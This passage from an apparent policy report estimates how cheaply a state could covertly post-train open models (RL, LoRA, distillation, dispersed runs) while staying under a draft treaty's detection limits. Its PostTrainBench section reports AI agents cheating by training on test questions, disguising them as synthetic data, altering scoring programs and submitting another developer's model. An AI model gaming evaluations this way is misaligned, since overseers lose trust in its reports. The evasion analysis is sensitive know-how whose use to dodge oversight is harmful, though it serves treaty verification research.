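A violator could probably start from the same base model that Xiaomi used for V2.6-Pro. Xiaomi released the weights of the V2.5 series, including the base model, under a licence that allows anyone to train them further, as it announced at the time. V2.5-Pro has the same number of total and active parameters as V2.6-Pro. It was pretrained on 27 trillion tokens, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*, the same number as in V2.6-Pro's text-only stage. 新智元 states that the pretrained base did not change. If so, most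 of the difference between an ordinary open model and a leading one came from work that another group could repeat on downloaded weights.

### Other runs with published costs

Xiaomi's bill is high by the standards of earlier open models. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the whole R1 programme, including the experimental R1-Zero, took 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, which it valued at $294,000. At 12.5 per cent utilisation, that is 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a ninth of the estimate Epoch AI had used for R1. MiniMax, another Chinese company, reported in June 2025 that the RL for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700.

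Unlike those two companies, the American start-up Prime Intellect did not pretrain its own base model. For INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, it took the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and gave it supervised fine-tuning and RL on 512 H200s over two months, using up to 750,000 GPU-hours. The result scored 88.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 82.0 for the version that Z.ai had post-trained itself. This shows that an outside group can beat a competent developer's own post-training on a chosen test.

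The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, provides a cleaner measure of how much continuing a run can add. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, it continued the same RL for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The new version, Olmo 3.1, gained about 5 points on AIME and 20 points on a test of following precise instructions.

Xiaomi's researchers also post-trained a model they had not pretrained, Qwen3.5-9B from the Chinese company Alibaba. They first fine-tuned it on 77 billion tokens generated by MiMo, a form of distillation, and then ran separate RL for programming, cybersecurity, office work and web design. By the standard formula, the fine-tuning took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in six days at 50 per cent utilisation. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line, the model's score rose from 27.0 to 37.1 after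 fine-tuning and to 52.8 after RL.

The table converts these reports into the number of chips a 90-day run would need, without adjusting GPU-hours for the type of chip. The developers reported the scores themselves, and the gaps in the last column are hard to compare because they come from different tests.

| Model | Who pretrained the base | Reported compute | Chips for 90 days | Score | Gap to a leading closed model of the time |
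|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Same company | 147,000 GPU-hours | 68 | AIME 2024: 15.6 before RL in R1-Zero, 79.8 for R1 | None (OpenAI o1, 79.2) |
| MiniMax-M1 (June 2025) | Same company | 258,000 GPU-hours | 120 | AIME 2024: 86.0 | 6 points (OpenAI o3) |
| INTELLECT-3 (November 2025) | Z.ai | Up to 750,000 GPU-hours | Up to 350 | AIME 2025: 88.0, against 82.0 for Z.ai's version | 7 points (Gemini 3 Pro) |
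| Olmo 3.1 Think (December 2025) | Same organisation | 113,000 GPU-hours for the extension | 52 | AIME: up about 5 points | Roughly 20 points |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September 2026) | Same company | $2.6 million | 230 to 600 | DeepSWE: 58.4 to 72.6 | 2 points (Claude Opus 5) |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash (September 2026) | Same company | $0.9 million | 80 to 210 | DeepSWE: 48.7 to 65.7 | 6 points (Claude Opus 5) |
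| Qwen3.5-9B, trained by Xiaomi (September 2026) | Alibaba | About 4 × 10^21 FLOP of fine-tuning, RL unpublished | About 1 for the fine-tuning | Terminal Bench 2.1: 27.0 to 52.8 | 36 points (Claude Opus 5) |

None of these runs would need more than 6 per cent of the chips at the detection limit. Among open models with known post-training budgets, only Cursor's Composer models exceed that share, at an estimated 9,300 and 17,500 chips, but those figures include continued pretraining.

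### Adapters: training a small addition to the model

All the estimates so far assume that the violator updates most of the model's weights. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Hu and colleagues introduced it in *LoRA* (2021).

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses

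W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,000, or 0.8 per cent as many. The adapter's rank, here 16, limits how complicated a change it can make.

LoRA mainly reduces the memory needed for training. Training every weight usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the training program stores gradients and running averages as well as the weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so it would need almost 11,000 gigabytes. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep undeclared hold 1,280 gigabytes. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small adapter instead. The frozen weights take up 671 gigabytes as 8-bit numbers, which leaves the rest of the memory for rollouts and the adapter. LoRA therefore removes much of the obstacle to training the largest open models on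 very small clusters.

LoRA saves much less compute. The model still has to generate every rollout and pass it through all its layers again for training. LoRA skips only calculating changes to the frozen weights, which lowers the total from about 8 FLOP per active parameter per token to 6. Sixteen H100s would still need just over a year to match the chip-hours DeepSeek used for R1.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is the best-known test of how much performance adapters lose compared with full training. In RL on mathematics problems, adapters matched full training, even at rank 1. This fits Ord's point about how little a model learns from each rollout. By his measure, the 750,000 rollouts in one of Xiaomi's runs would provide at most 750,000 bits from test results alone. An adapter with millions of adjustable numbers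 can easily store that much.

Supervised fine-tuning is different from RL because every token carries information. Schulman and his colleagues found that adapters matched full training on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. Adapters also handled very large batches less well. Both limits matter for repeating Xiaomi's work with adapters. Xiaomi's RL used batches of 25,000 rollouts, and the mid-training before it, which probably accounts for most of the improvement, was the kind of large-data training where small adapters do worst. The RL experiments by Schulman's team used models of about 8 billion parameters and short mathematical answers, so it is still unknown whether adapters match full training on long agent tasks.

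### Letting an AI agent do the post-training

Cheap compute is of limited use to a state that has no one who knows how to run the training. PostTrainBench, a benchmark from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the research group Thoughtful Lab, measures how far AI agents can replace such people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised its first results in his newsletter in March 2026 (*ImportAI 449*).

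In the benchmark, an agent receives a small base model, a target test and ten hours on a single H100. It has to find data, choose a training method and write the whole training program without human help. There are four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests that include mathematics, programming, science and medical questions. Even at the chip's peak speed, ten hours supply only 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/2,800 of the MIRI draft's post-training limit.

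The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent, closing about a third of the gap to the 51.1 per cent scored by the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained. The developers had far more compute and time, though each agent could concentrate on one test. Agents' scores rose quickly, from 9.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 21.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 a few months later.

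Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, disguising those questions as synthetic data, or altering the scoring program. In one case Claude downloaded a model that the model's developer had already post-trained and submitted that instead. More capable agents were better at finding such shortcuts. A government that relied on an agent for covert training would need someone who could tell a real improvement from a faked one. That still takes fewer people than doing all the work by hand, so there would be fewer potential informers.

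### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes them reliable

A state that can use only permitted base models must start from what those models learned in pretraining. Researchers disagree about how much this limits what RL can achieve.

The usual evidence is a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, then

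pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1 per cent but a pass@256 of 92 per cent. Pass@k with a large k shows what a model can do at all, while pass@1 shows what it does reliably.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model solves each of two problems in 1 per cent of its attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 90 per cent and never solves the second. The trained model is far more useful, because its average pass@1 has risen from 1 to 45 per cent, but it can solve fewer problems, so its average pass@256 has fallen from 92 to 50 per cent.

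Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared base models with RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained versions solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but the base models caught up and often overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. They concluded that RL mostly made the models favour solutions the base models could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems the models could solve.

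Large values of k can make a base model look better at mathematics than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand to guard against lucky guesses. Their programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

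Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that most RL runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some logic puzzles on which the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, and pass@k at high k still fell on some mathematics tests where it had already done well. The run took about 16,000 H100-hours, which 8 H100s could supply in 90 days. Because the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the experiment doesn't show that RL alone can take an ordinary base model as far.

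Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made, but it also reinforced wrong moves. These effects help explain why the chance of success in 16 attempts hardly changed for the larger models. Shen and colleagues also cite Yuan and colleagues, who found that RL can combine existing skills into new ones, and Sun and colleagues, who saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

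RL is unlikely to have a hard limit on what it can find, but very likely to have a practical one. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6 per cent of 16-attempt groups will contain a success. The model learns nothing from the other 98.4 per cent, and Xiaomi's system discards them. The model can still learn to solve a hard problem through RL if practice on easier ones makes a first success more likely. *MiMo-V2.6* describes mid-training as a way to give RL more to explore, which fits the view that the starting model largely determines what RL can find.

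### What each answer would mean for a violator

If Yue and colleagues are right, inspectors could learn a lot about the danger of a permitted base model before anyone trained it further. They could give it thousands of attempts at a dangerous task and see whether it ever succeeded. If it sometimes did, a modest, easily hidden RL run would be enough to make it reliable, while a model that never succeeded would be fairly safe to leave in circulation, at least as far as RL is concerned.

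If ProRL is closer to the truth, testing the base model gives much less reassurance, because a long run could produce abilities that the base model would not show in any number of attempts. A state would then have a reason to keep training, which ought to make its site easier to find. But the run Nvidia offered as evidence would fit under the MIRI draft's cap on undeclared chips. Only a much larger version of the same effect, in a much larger model, would bring a violator near the detection limit.

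The distinction between sharpening existing abilities and teaching new ones also matters less for long tasks than it first appears. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a chain of 100 steps in 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds in 90 per cent. Improving reliability can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, even if it has learned no new skill. That makes the distinction a poor reason for a treaty to tolerate small amounts of RL.

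### Gains that shrink on new tests

The value of a low-cost run depends on whether its gains carry over to tasks that the developer did not have in mind. Xiaomi's results include some evidence that they do. When its researchers tested a model in three agent programs left out of training, including the coding tools Codex and Claude Code, its average DeepSWE score still rose from about 50 to 66 per cent. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reported for VentureBeat that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave Pro 46 points on its general index, the best score for any open-weight model at the time. The leading closed models were still about 7 points ahead on that index.

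The gap was wider on a newer version of Terminal Bench. Pro scored 89.9 on version 2.1, slightly above Claude Opus 5's 89.1, but on version 4.0 it scored 34.9 to Claude Opus 5's 49.0. Scores near the maximum leave little room for a stronger model to pull ahead, so Xiaomi's apparent parity on the older version may come partly from the test rather than the training.

Xiaomi's smaller experiment with Qwen3.5-9B had a similar result. RL added an average of 10.2 points on four in-house tests built from the same kinds of tasks as the training set, but only 5.9 on seven public tests. The sample is small, and one public test improved by as much as the best in-house one. Still, a violator who judged a run by tests resembling its training tasks would probably overestimate how much the model had improved.

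Some gains from post-training have little to do with what the model was supposed to learn. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Its score on a standard set of mathematics problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Claims about low-cost RL therefore deserve a good deal of suspicion if they rest on a single family of base models and one old mathematics test.

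Cybersecurity is probably the area where the difference matters most to a hostile state. Xiaomi trained its models to reproduce known software vulnerabilities by finding an input that triggers a particular bug. On CyberGym, which tests this skill, Pro scored 94.0, up from 40.0 for its predecessor. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack, Pro scored 47.9, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5. Flash scored only 25.3 on ExploitBench, although it had slightly beaten Pro on CyberGym. Cybersecurity made up only 4 per cent of the RL tasks, so a state that devoted a whole run to writing attacks might do considerably better. It would need a large supply of suitable practice tasks. Xiaomi's release contains about 1,000 tasks for reproducing bugs and none for turning them into attacks.

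## Costs that the price of a cheap run leaves out

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on one successful RL run. That figure excludes the cost of the experiments that led up to the run and of the tens of thousands of practice tasks the model worked through. A state that repeated the run would also need chips to use the finished model. If these extra costs were large enough, the whole violation might need a visible site even though the run does not.

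### Experiments

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that training released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research computing, 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's. The rest went to trials at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over twelve months, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million. Epoch AI had earlier estimated OpenAI's total for 2024 at $5 billion. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu added up the training compute of the models released in a twelve-month window starting three months later, because companies pay for computing before a model comes out. They converted that compute into GPU-hours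 and multiplied the result by a rental price.

Outsiders don't know the utilisation or the price, so Denain and Wu drew both at random 50,000 times from plausible ranges, such as $1.50 to $3 for a GPU-hour. They give two ranges for utilisation in RL, 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. The lower range raises the estimated cost of RL runs, and therefore the share of final training.

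MiniMax's share depends heavily on the video generator Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12 per cent, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total covers only rented computing, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 per cent.

Dividing 1 by each of the three shares gives 10.4, 4.4 and 8.1, so the companies spent roughly 4 to 10 times as much on all their research computing as on their final runs. Applying that multiplier to Xiaomi's RL run gives $10 million to $26 million. This is only a rough guide, because the companies' research also covered pretraining and products that a violator would not need. The multiplier applies to spending, and so roughly to chip-hours. It would be smaller for FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during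 experiments than during a final run.

A state that copies published methods should need fewer experiments, but Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found only weak evidence of it. The effect should lead companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training. MiniMax does, but its share would hardly stand out without its video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

Xiaomi's paper gives a clearer idea of how much a violator saves by reading a published result instead of running the experiment. The researchers compared two runs of the full Pro model to show that RL was overloading parts of it, and one run went at least 20 steps with the fault uncorrected. If those steps were as large as the ones in the final run, they cost about $1.7 million, two-thirds of the published price.

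Some trial and error would remain. *MiMo-V2.6* lists the breakdowns that interrupted the two final runs, including memory errors on the chips, a network fault that cut off the grader, and bad estimates of rollout length after a restart. A state with different chips and less experienced engineers would run into other faults. A multiplier of about 2 seems reasonable for a competent follower, though no data support that exact number.

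A state could also run the experiments outside the hidden site. The MIRI draft requires no permission for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, so it could test methods on small models at a declared facility and keep only the large runs secret.

### Borrowed teachers

Distillation avoids much of this work, because a weaker model, the student, learns to imitate solutions that a stronger one, the teacher, has already found. In early 2025, alongside R1, DeepSeek released six small models that it had made by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, mostly solutions written by an RL-trained model of its own. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, while a base model of the same size scored 47.0 after DeepSeek applied RL to it directly. A few weeks later Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), roughly doubled another 32-billion-parameter model's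 AIME score with 1,000 worked solutions from Google's Gemini. Their training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep undeclared. Even if the chips had run at peak speed, the training would have used about 1/400 of the compute at which the draft starts to require monitoring.

These prices leave out the cost of training the teacher model. R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, on top of 2.66 million for pretraining V3, and Google has not published what Gemini cost. The low cost of MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, the small model that Xiaomi made from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, also depends on its teacher. Across the 11 tests that Xiaomi reports, learning from MiMo's solutions raised the average score by 16 points, and the RL that followed added 7.5. The student learned to reproduce about 27 billion of the 77 billion tokens in the training set. If Pro was the teacher, generating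 those 27 billion tokens would have taken roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and pretraining Pro took over 3,000 times as much.

Xiaomi also used teacher models to train its large models. After the RL run, it trained separate teachers for particular kinds of work, including some that are hard to score automatically, such as game development. The main model then attempted tasks while the teachers assessed its output token by token. The final benchmark scores reflect this stage, but the $2.6 million appears to cover only the RL before it.

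Developers of closed models consider distillation a serious threat. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models, and so gaining near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's earlier claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If the replies averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 26 billion tokens, about as many as Xiaomi's student model learned to reproduce.

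These are claims by a company that sells the models in question and is asking for tighter export controls. The essay doesn't measure how much any Chinese model gained. Anthropic also argues that laboratories need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively, but doesn't say how much. The published cases suggest it is low. Training a model with Pro's 42 billion active parameters on the same 77 billion tokens would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 10 H100s could supply in 90 days at 25 per cent utilisation.

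A treaty's effect on this route depends on which teacher models stay available. If it stops the training of new frontier models but lets companies keep serving existing ones, a state could still use those to improve a permitted open model, but only until the open model matched them. Providers could watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, but the state could also collect the answers before signing. As plain text, 77 billion tokens take up about 300 gigabytes and fit on a laptop.

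If the treaty withdrew the closed models as well, a state could still use the permitted models as teachers, and no provider would be there to notice. But imitating the best permitted model would give it roughly what it could already run lawfully. It could combine the strengths of several models or put a large model's skills into a smaller one that needs fewer chips. To go much further, it would have to pay for its own RL, though only once, because the improved model could then teach others.

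### Tasks and graders

An RL environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a copy of a software project or an imitation website. A task is an instruction for the model and a way to score the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build environments, several of whom said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000.

The environments can cost much more. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives a price of about $20,000 for an imitation website, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

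At these prices, the tasks for a run like Xiaomi's would cost more than the run itself. Thirty steps of 1,568 tasks would require about 47,000 tasks if none were repeated, costing $9 million at the lower price and $94 million at the higher. Xiaomi hasn't said how often tasks recurred, but a five-figure number of distinct tasks is realistic, since DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks for V3.2, according to Kourabi and Patel. The largest developers, by contrast, spend more on computing than on tasks. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while projections put OpenAI's research computing for 2026 at about $19 billion.

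Automation greatly lowers the price. SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, started with 450,000 proposed changes to 30,000 open-source software projects. A language model wrote instructions for installing each project. SWE-rebench kept a change only if at least one test failed before it and passed afterwards, which left 21,336 tasks.

AI agents can also invent tasks from scratch. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the cost at $4.10 per environment and $0.18 per task. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes 100 artificial environments that yield 51,566 candidate tasks. Building them took 206 million tokens, or about 4,000 per candidate, which excludes writing out and checking the tasks. *AutoDataBench* (2026) gives higher estimates of $4.81 to $27.69 per usable task because it includes the cost of rejected tasks, but it leaves out the model calls needed to test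 a task's difficulty. At the *AutoDataBench* estimates, 47,000 tasks would cost between $0.2 million and $1.3 million.

A developer who saves money by using cheap tasks may waste far more on compute. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) predicted that rollouts would soon reach 500,000 tokens. With 64 attempts per task and a price of $15 per million tokens, one task would use $480 of compute in a single run and $2,400 over five runs. The three work at Mechanize, which sells carefully made tasks, and the $15 is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4, not what the computing cost.

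Xiaomi's run cost about $55 for each group of 16 attempts. If spending on tasks should roughly match spending on compute, as Erdil and colleagues argue, a violator with Xiaomi's costs should pay tens of dollars per task, not thousands. AI-written tasks already cost about that much, and Xiaomi relied heavily on them.

Some of the money goes to checking the tasks and environments. Xiaomi had one agent attempt each coding task four times and a second agent look for disagreements between the score and the quality of the work. Another agent searched the environments for ways to cheat and found many that the researchers had not seen. The main run could have used at most 32,000 coding tasks. If each attempt cost about $1.50, as a rollout in the main run did, four attempts at every task would cost roughly $190,000.

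Grading during Pro's run cost about $330,000, which the $2.6 million already includes. This cost varies greatly with the skill being trained. For office documents and visual design, Xiaomi used a language model to do much of the scoring. For cybersecurity tasks, a program only had to check whether the software crashed in the right place and way, which takes almost no computing. In biology, Kourabi and Patel note that a single experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Even at $100 each, 750,000 attempts would cost $75 million and require a large laboratory, so the cheap recipe doesn't extend to skills that only physical experiments can test.

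Anyone can reuse public tasks, but they become less useful as a model improves. People whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to solve a task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solved it about 70 per cent of the time. The roughly 7,000 tasks that Xiaomi released would fill fewer than five steps of a run like Xiaomi's, and many would be too easy for a stronger model. A violator would therefore have to keep making harder tasks. In cybersecurity, it could draw on OSS-Fuzz, a public programme that has confirmed tens of thousands of software bugs.

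Programmers can write the training tasks in an ordinary office without knowing what they are for, so this work doesn't enlarge the hidden site. Xiaomi's environments also suit a cluster with no outside connection, since they store files and imitation software locally. Research tasks that search the live web carry a greater risk of detection. *OffSeeker* (2026) bases its cost estimates on 15 searches per task at $1 per thousand searches. At that rate, 750,000 rollouts would cost only about $11,000 in search fees, but a search company would receive about 11 million queries.

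### Running the improved model

A state gains nothing from better weights until it runs them, but the minimum hardware is modest. vLLM's *MiMo V2.5*, a guide to running Xiaomi's previous 310-billion-parameter model, lists four H200s. MiMo-V2.6-Flash has the same number of parameters, so a state could probably run a secretly improved copy on a single server.

How much work the model could do depends on the number of chips. Xiaomi's run gives an estimate, because generating rollouts is the same kind of computing as using the finished model. Pro's 750,000 rollouts took 43.8 per cent of the budget. A cluster just large enough to do the whole run in 90 days (230 to 600 chips) could therefore complete about 19,000 similar tasks a day after training, each a substantial piece of programming or office work.

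That is enough for a narrow purpose. A hundred attempts to find a flaw in each of 1,000 programs would take a little over five days. If the state had used less RL and compensated with ten times as much computing per task, the trade-off that Ord's estimates suggest, the same work would take about 52 days.

Using the model throughout an economy or a large army would require far more chips than the detection limit of 10,000. One task a day for each of ten million people would need 120,000 to 310,000. Anthropic's essay treats this kind of computing, along with training, as essential to national power. But a state would probably not do this work at the hidden site. Running permitted models in declared data centres is lawful, and if inspectors couldn't tell which weights a server had loaded, the state could run its improved copy there.

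### The whole programme

The RL stage of a run like Pro's took between 500,000 and 1.3 million GPU-hours, depending on what Xiaomi paid for chips. The total should also include mid-training, but Xiaomi has not published the amount. Kourabi and Patel report that Meta used a trillion tokens to mid-train a recent coding model. Training a model of Pro's size on that many tokens would take 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 280,000 H100-hours at 25 per cent utilisation. Mid-training alone would use two and a half times the compute that the MIRI draft allows for post-training.

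The table adds the two stages and then applies different multipliers to account for experiments. The multipliers already cover synthetic data, so the table has no separate entry for the computing needed to make and check tasks. All the figures are this report's own calculations, made as if Xiaomi's chips were H100s.

| What the total includes | GPU-hours | Chips for 90 days | Chips for one year |
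|---|---|---|---|
| RL run only | 0.5 to 1.3 million | 230 to 600 | 60 to 150 |
| RL and mid-training | 0.8 to 1.6 million | 360 to 730 | 90 to 180 |
| With experiments, multiplier of 2 (a competent follower) | 1.6 to 3.2 million | 720 to 1,500 | 180 to 360 |
| With experiments, multiplier of 4 | 3.1 to 6.3 million | 1,400 to 2,900 | 360 to 720 |
| With experiments, multiplier of 10 | 7.8 to 16 million | 3,600 to 7,300 | 890 to 1,800 |

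None of these programmes crosses the detection limit. The largest would come fairly close if the state did everything in 90 days, since 7,300 H100s draw about 7 megawatts. Nobody has tested the satellite classifier in that range. But experiments have to come before the final run, and Xiaomi's research took nearly six months, so the one-year column is more realistic. The largest programme in that column needs 1,800 chips, and a cluster of that size would be smaller than one of the data centres the classifier missed.

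Mid-training is the stage most likely to make the estimate too low. Kourabi and Patel expect that OpenAI uses five to ten times as many tokens for it as Meta did. With five trillion tokens, the higher estimate for RL and a multiplier of 10, the programme would take about 27 million GPU-hours. A state that wanted to finish in 90 days would need 12,600 chips, and its programme would probably be visible, while a state that could wait a year would need 3,100.

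## Whether a large reinforcement learning run needs one large site

The chip counts so far are for a violator that keeps all its chips in one building. Frontier pretraining more or less requires that, or at least a few very large buildings with fast links between them. RL doesn't require either, so a violator could do a 10,000-chip run without putting all the chips at one site.

### What has to travel between the chips

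In pretraining, thousands of chips process different pieces of text at the same time. After every step they combine the weight changes they have computed, and none can continue until the exchange is finished. Developers therefore place the chips close together and connect them with links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second.

An RL run divides into two jobs. The chips that update the weights, known as the trainer, still have to exchange data constantly, but the chips that generate rollouts need only a fairly recent copy of the model and some tasks to attempt. The rollout chips don't need to exchange data with each other, and they send mostly text back to the trainer. A batch of 4,096 rollouts with 10,000 tokens each comes to about 160 megabytes, while the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up more than 60 gigabytes. Most of the traffic therefore goes from the trainer to the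 rollout chips, once per step.

The share of a run that can move away from the trainer varies. With the same split as Xiaomi's run for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a 10,000-chip run would still need about 4,400 chips at the trainer's site. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that rollouts took 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as weight updates. At that ratio, the 10,000-chip run would need only about 2,000 chips at the trainer's site. The ratio is surprisingly high, since generating a token takes only a third as much arithmetic as learning from it. Either the run discarded more than nine-tenths of the tokens it generated, or the ratio reflects the capacity of the chips rather than the arithmetic they did. Xiaomi's split is probably the safer guide for long agent tasks.

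### Runs that developers have already dispersed

INTELLECT-2 was the first RL run of a 32-billion-parameter model on computers around the world. Volunteers generated rollouts on their own chips, and Prime Intellect, the start-up that later trained INTELLECT-3, updated the weights on its own cluster. Sending out each new set of weights took 14 minutes on average. Each training step took about 22 minutes, and the cluster trained on one batch while the volunteers generated the next, so its chips were seldom idle.

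The finished model was hardly better than QwQ-32B, the open Alibaba reasoning model it was trained from. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute this to the starting model having already had a great deal of RL. That is plausible, but it means the run is better evidence that dispersed RL can be done than that it produces large gains.

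Systems published in 2026 cover both smaller and much larger models. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions across North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, and came within 8.91 per cent of the speed of an ideal single data centre. *ECHO-2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with a small trainer in a data centre and rollouts on cheap computers elsewhere. In *TensorHub* (2026), the trainer and the rollout chips were in two separate data centres. When the weights were updated, the first two rollout chips waited 2.5 seconds for the new ones. The other chips copied them locally and waited less than half a second.

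Cursor's Composer 2 is the most important case because it involved a trillion-parameter open model and had a commercial result. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the run used chips in three regions, with rollout clusters in the United States and Europe. The trainer uploaded each update to ordinary cloud storage, and every cluster downloaded it from there without a direct connection to the trainer. Fireworks AI, which ran the rollouts, says in its post *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* that there were three or four clusters, with delays of minutes between them.

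| Source | Parameters | Where the chips were | Reported effect on speed or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 32 billion | One trainer cluster, volunteers worldwide | Little idle time at the trainer |
| Ruan and colleagues | 4 to 14 billion | Up to four regions | At most 8.91 per cent slower than an ideal single site |
| *ECHO-2* | 4 and 8 billion | One trainer, rollouts over long-distance links | Same quality as centralised training |
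| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | 1.04 trillion | Three regions | Transfers never held up the trainer |

Only Ruan and colleagues report a measured loss of speed compared with a single site, and their models are small. Cursor and Fireworks AI were describing their own products. But Cursor dispersed its run even though it had no reason to hide anything. Ruan and colleagues say this was because no single region had room for the trainer, the rollout chips and all the simulated computers on which the model practised.

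### What limits dispersal

Sending out new weights used to be the main obstacle to splitting a run across sites. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. A fast link inside a data centre can send that in 1.3 seconds, but an ordinary 1-gigabit connection takes 128 seconds. Generating the rollouts for a step took only about 45 seconds in the same example, so the chips would have been idle most of the time.

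This obstacle has shrunk because an RL step changes few of the model's weights. Ruan and colleagues found that only 1 to 3 per cent of the weights differed after a step, in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Part of the reason is that many changes are rounded away in the 16-bit numbers that the rollout chips use. The trainer can therefore send only the differences. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* cites an average update of about 22 gigabytes, or 1.98 per cent of the full model. At the average speed of the INTELLECT-2 transfers, sending that update would take five minutes, compared with about four hours for the full model.

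Delays also make rollouts stale, because the model has changed by the time they reach the trainer. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rollouts up to four steps old did no harm. But Ruan and colleagues argue that a lag of several steps harms the model's quality, and they limit it to one. Cursor also tries to keep the lag short by letting rollout chips switch to newer weights in the middle of a task.

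Some kinds of training tolerate much less delay than others. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) gives the example of distillation in which the student learns from its own current attempts. Xiaomi's last training stage, which uses teacher models, appears to work this way, so a violator copying the whole recipe might find that stage harder to spread across sites than the RL before it.

The size of the model sets the minimum hardware for each site. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes even with 8-bit numbers, so every rollout site would need at least 13 H100s, which in practice means two servers. The trainer needs far more, because updating every weight of Composer 2's base model at the usual 16 bytes per parameter would take over 16,000 gigabytes, or about 210 H100s in one place. These minimums rule out spreading such a run across home computers, but they are much too low to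 require a building large enough to spot in satellite images.

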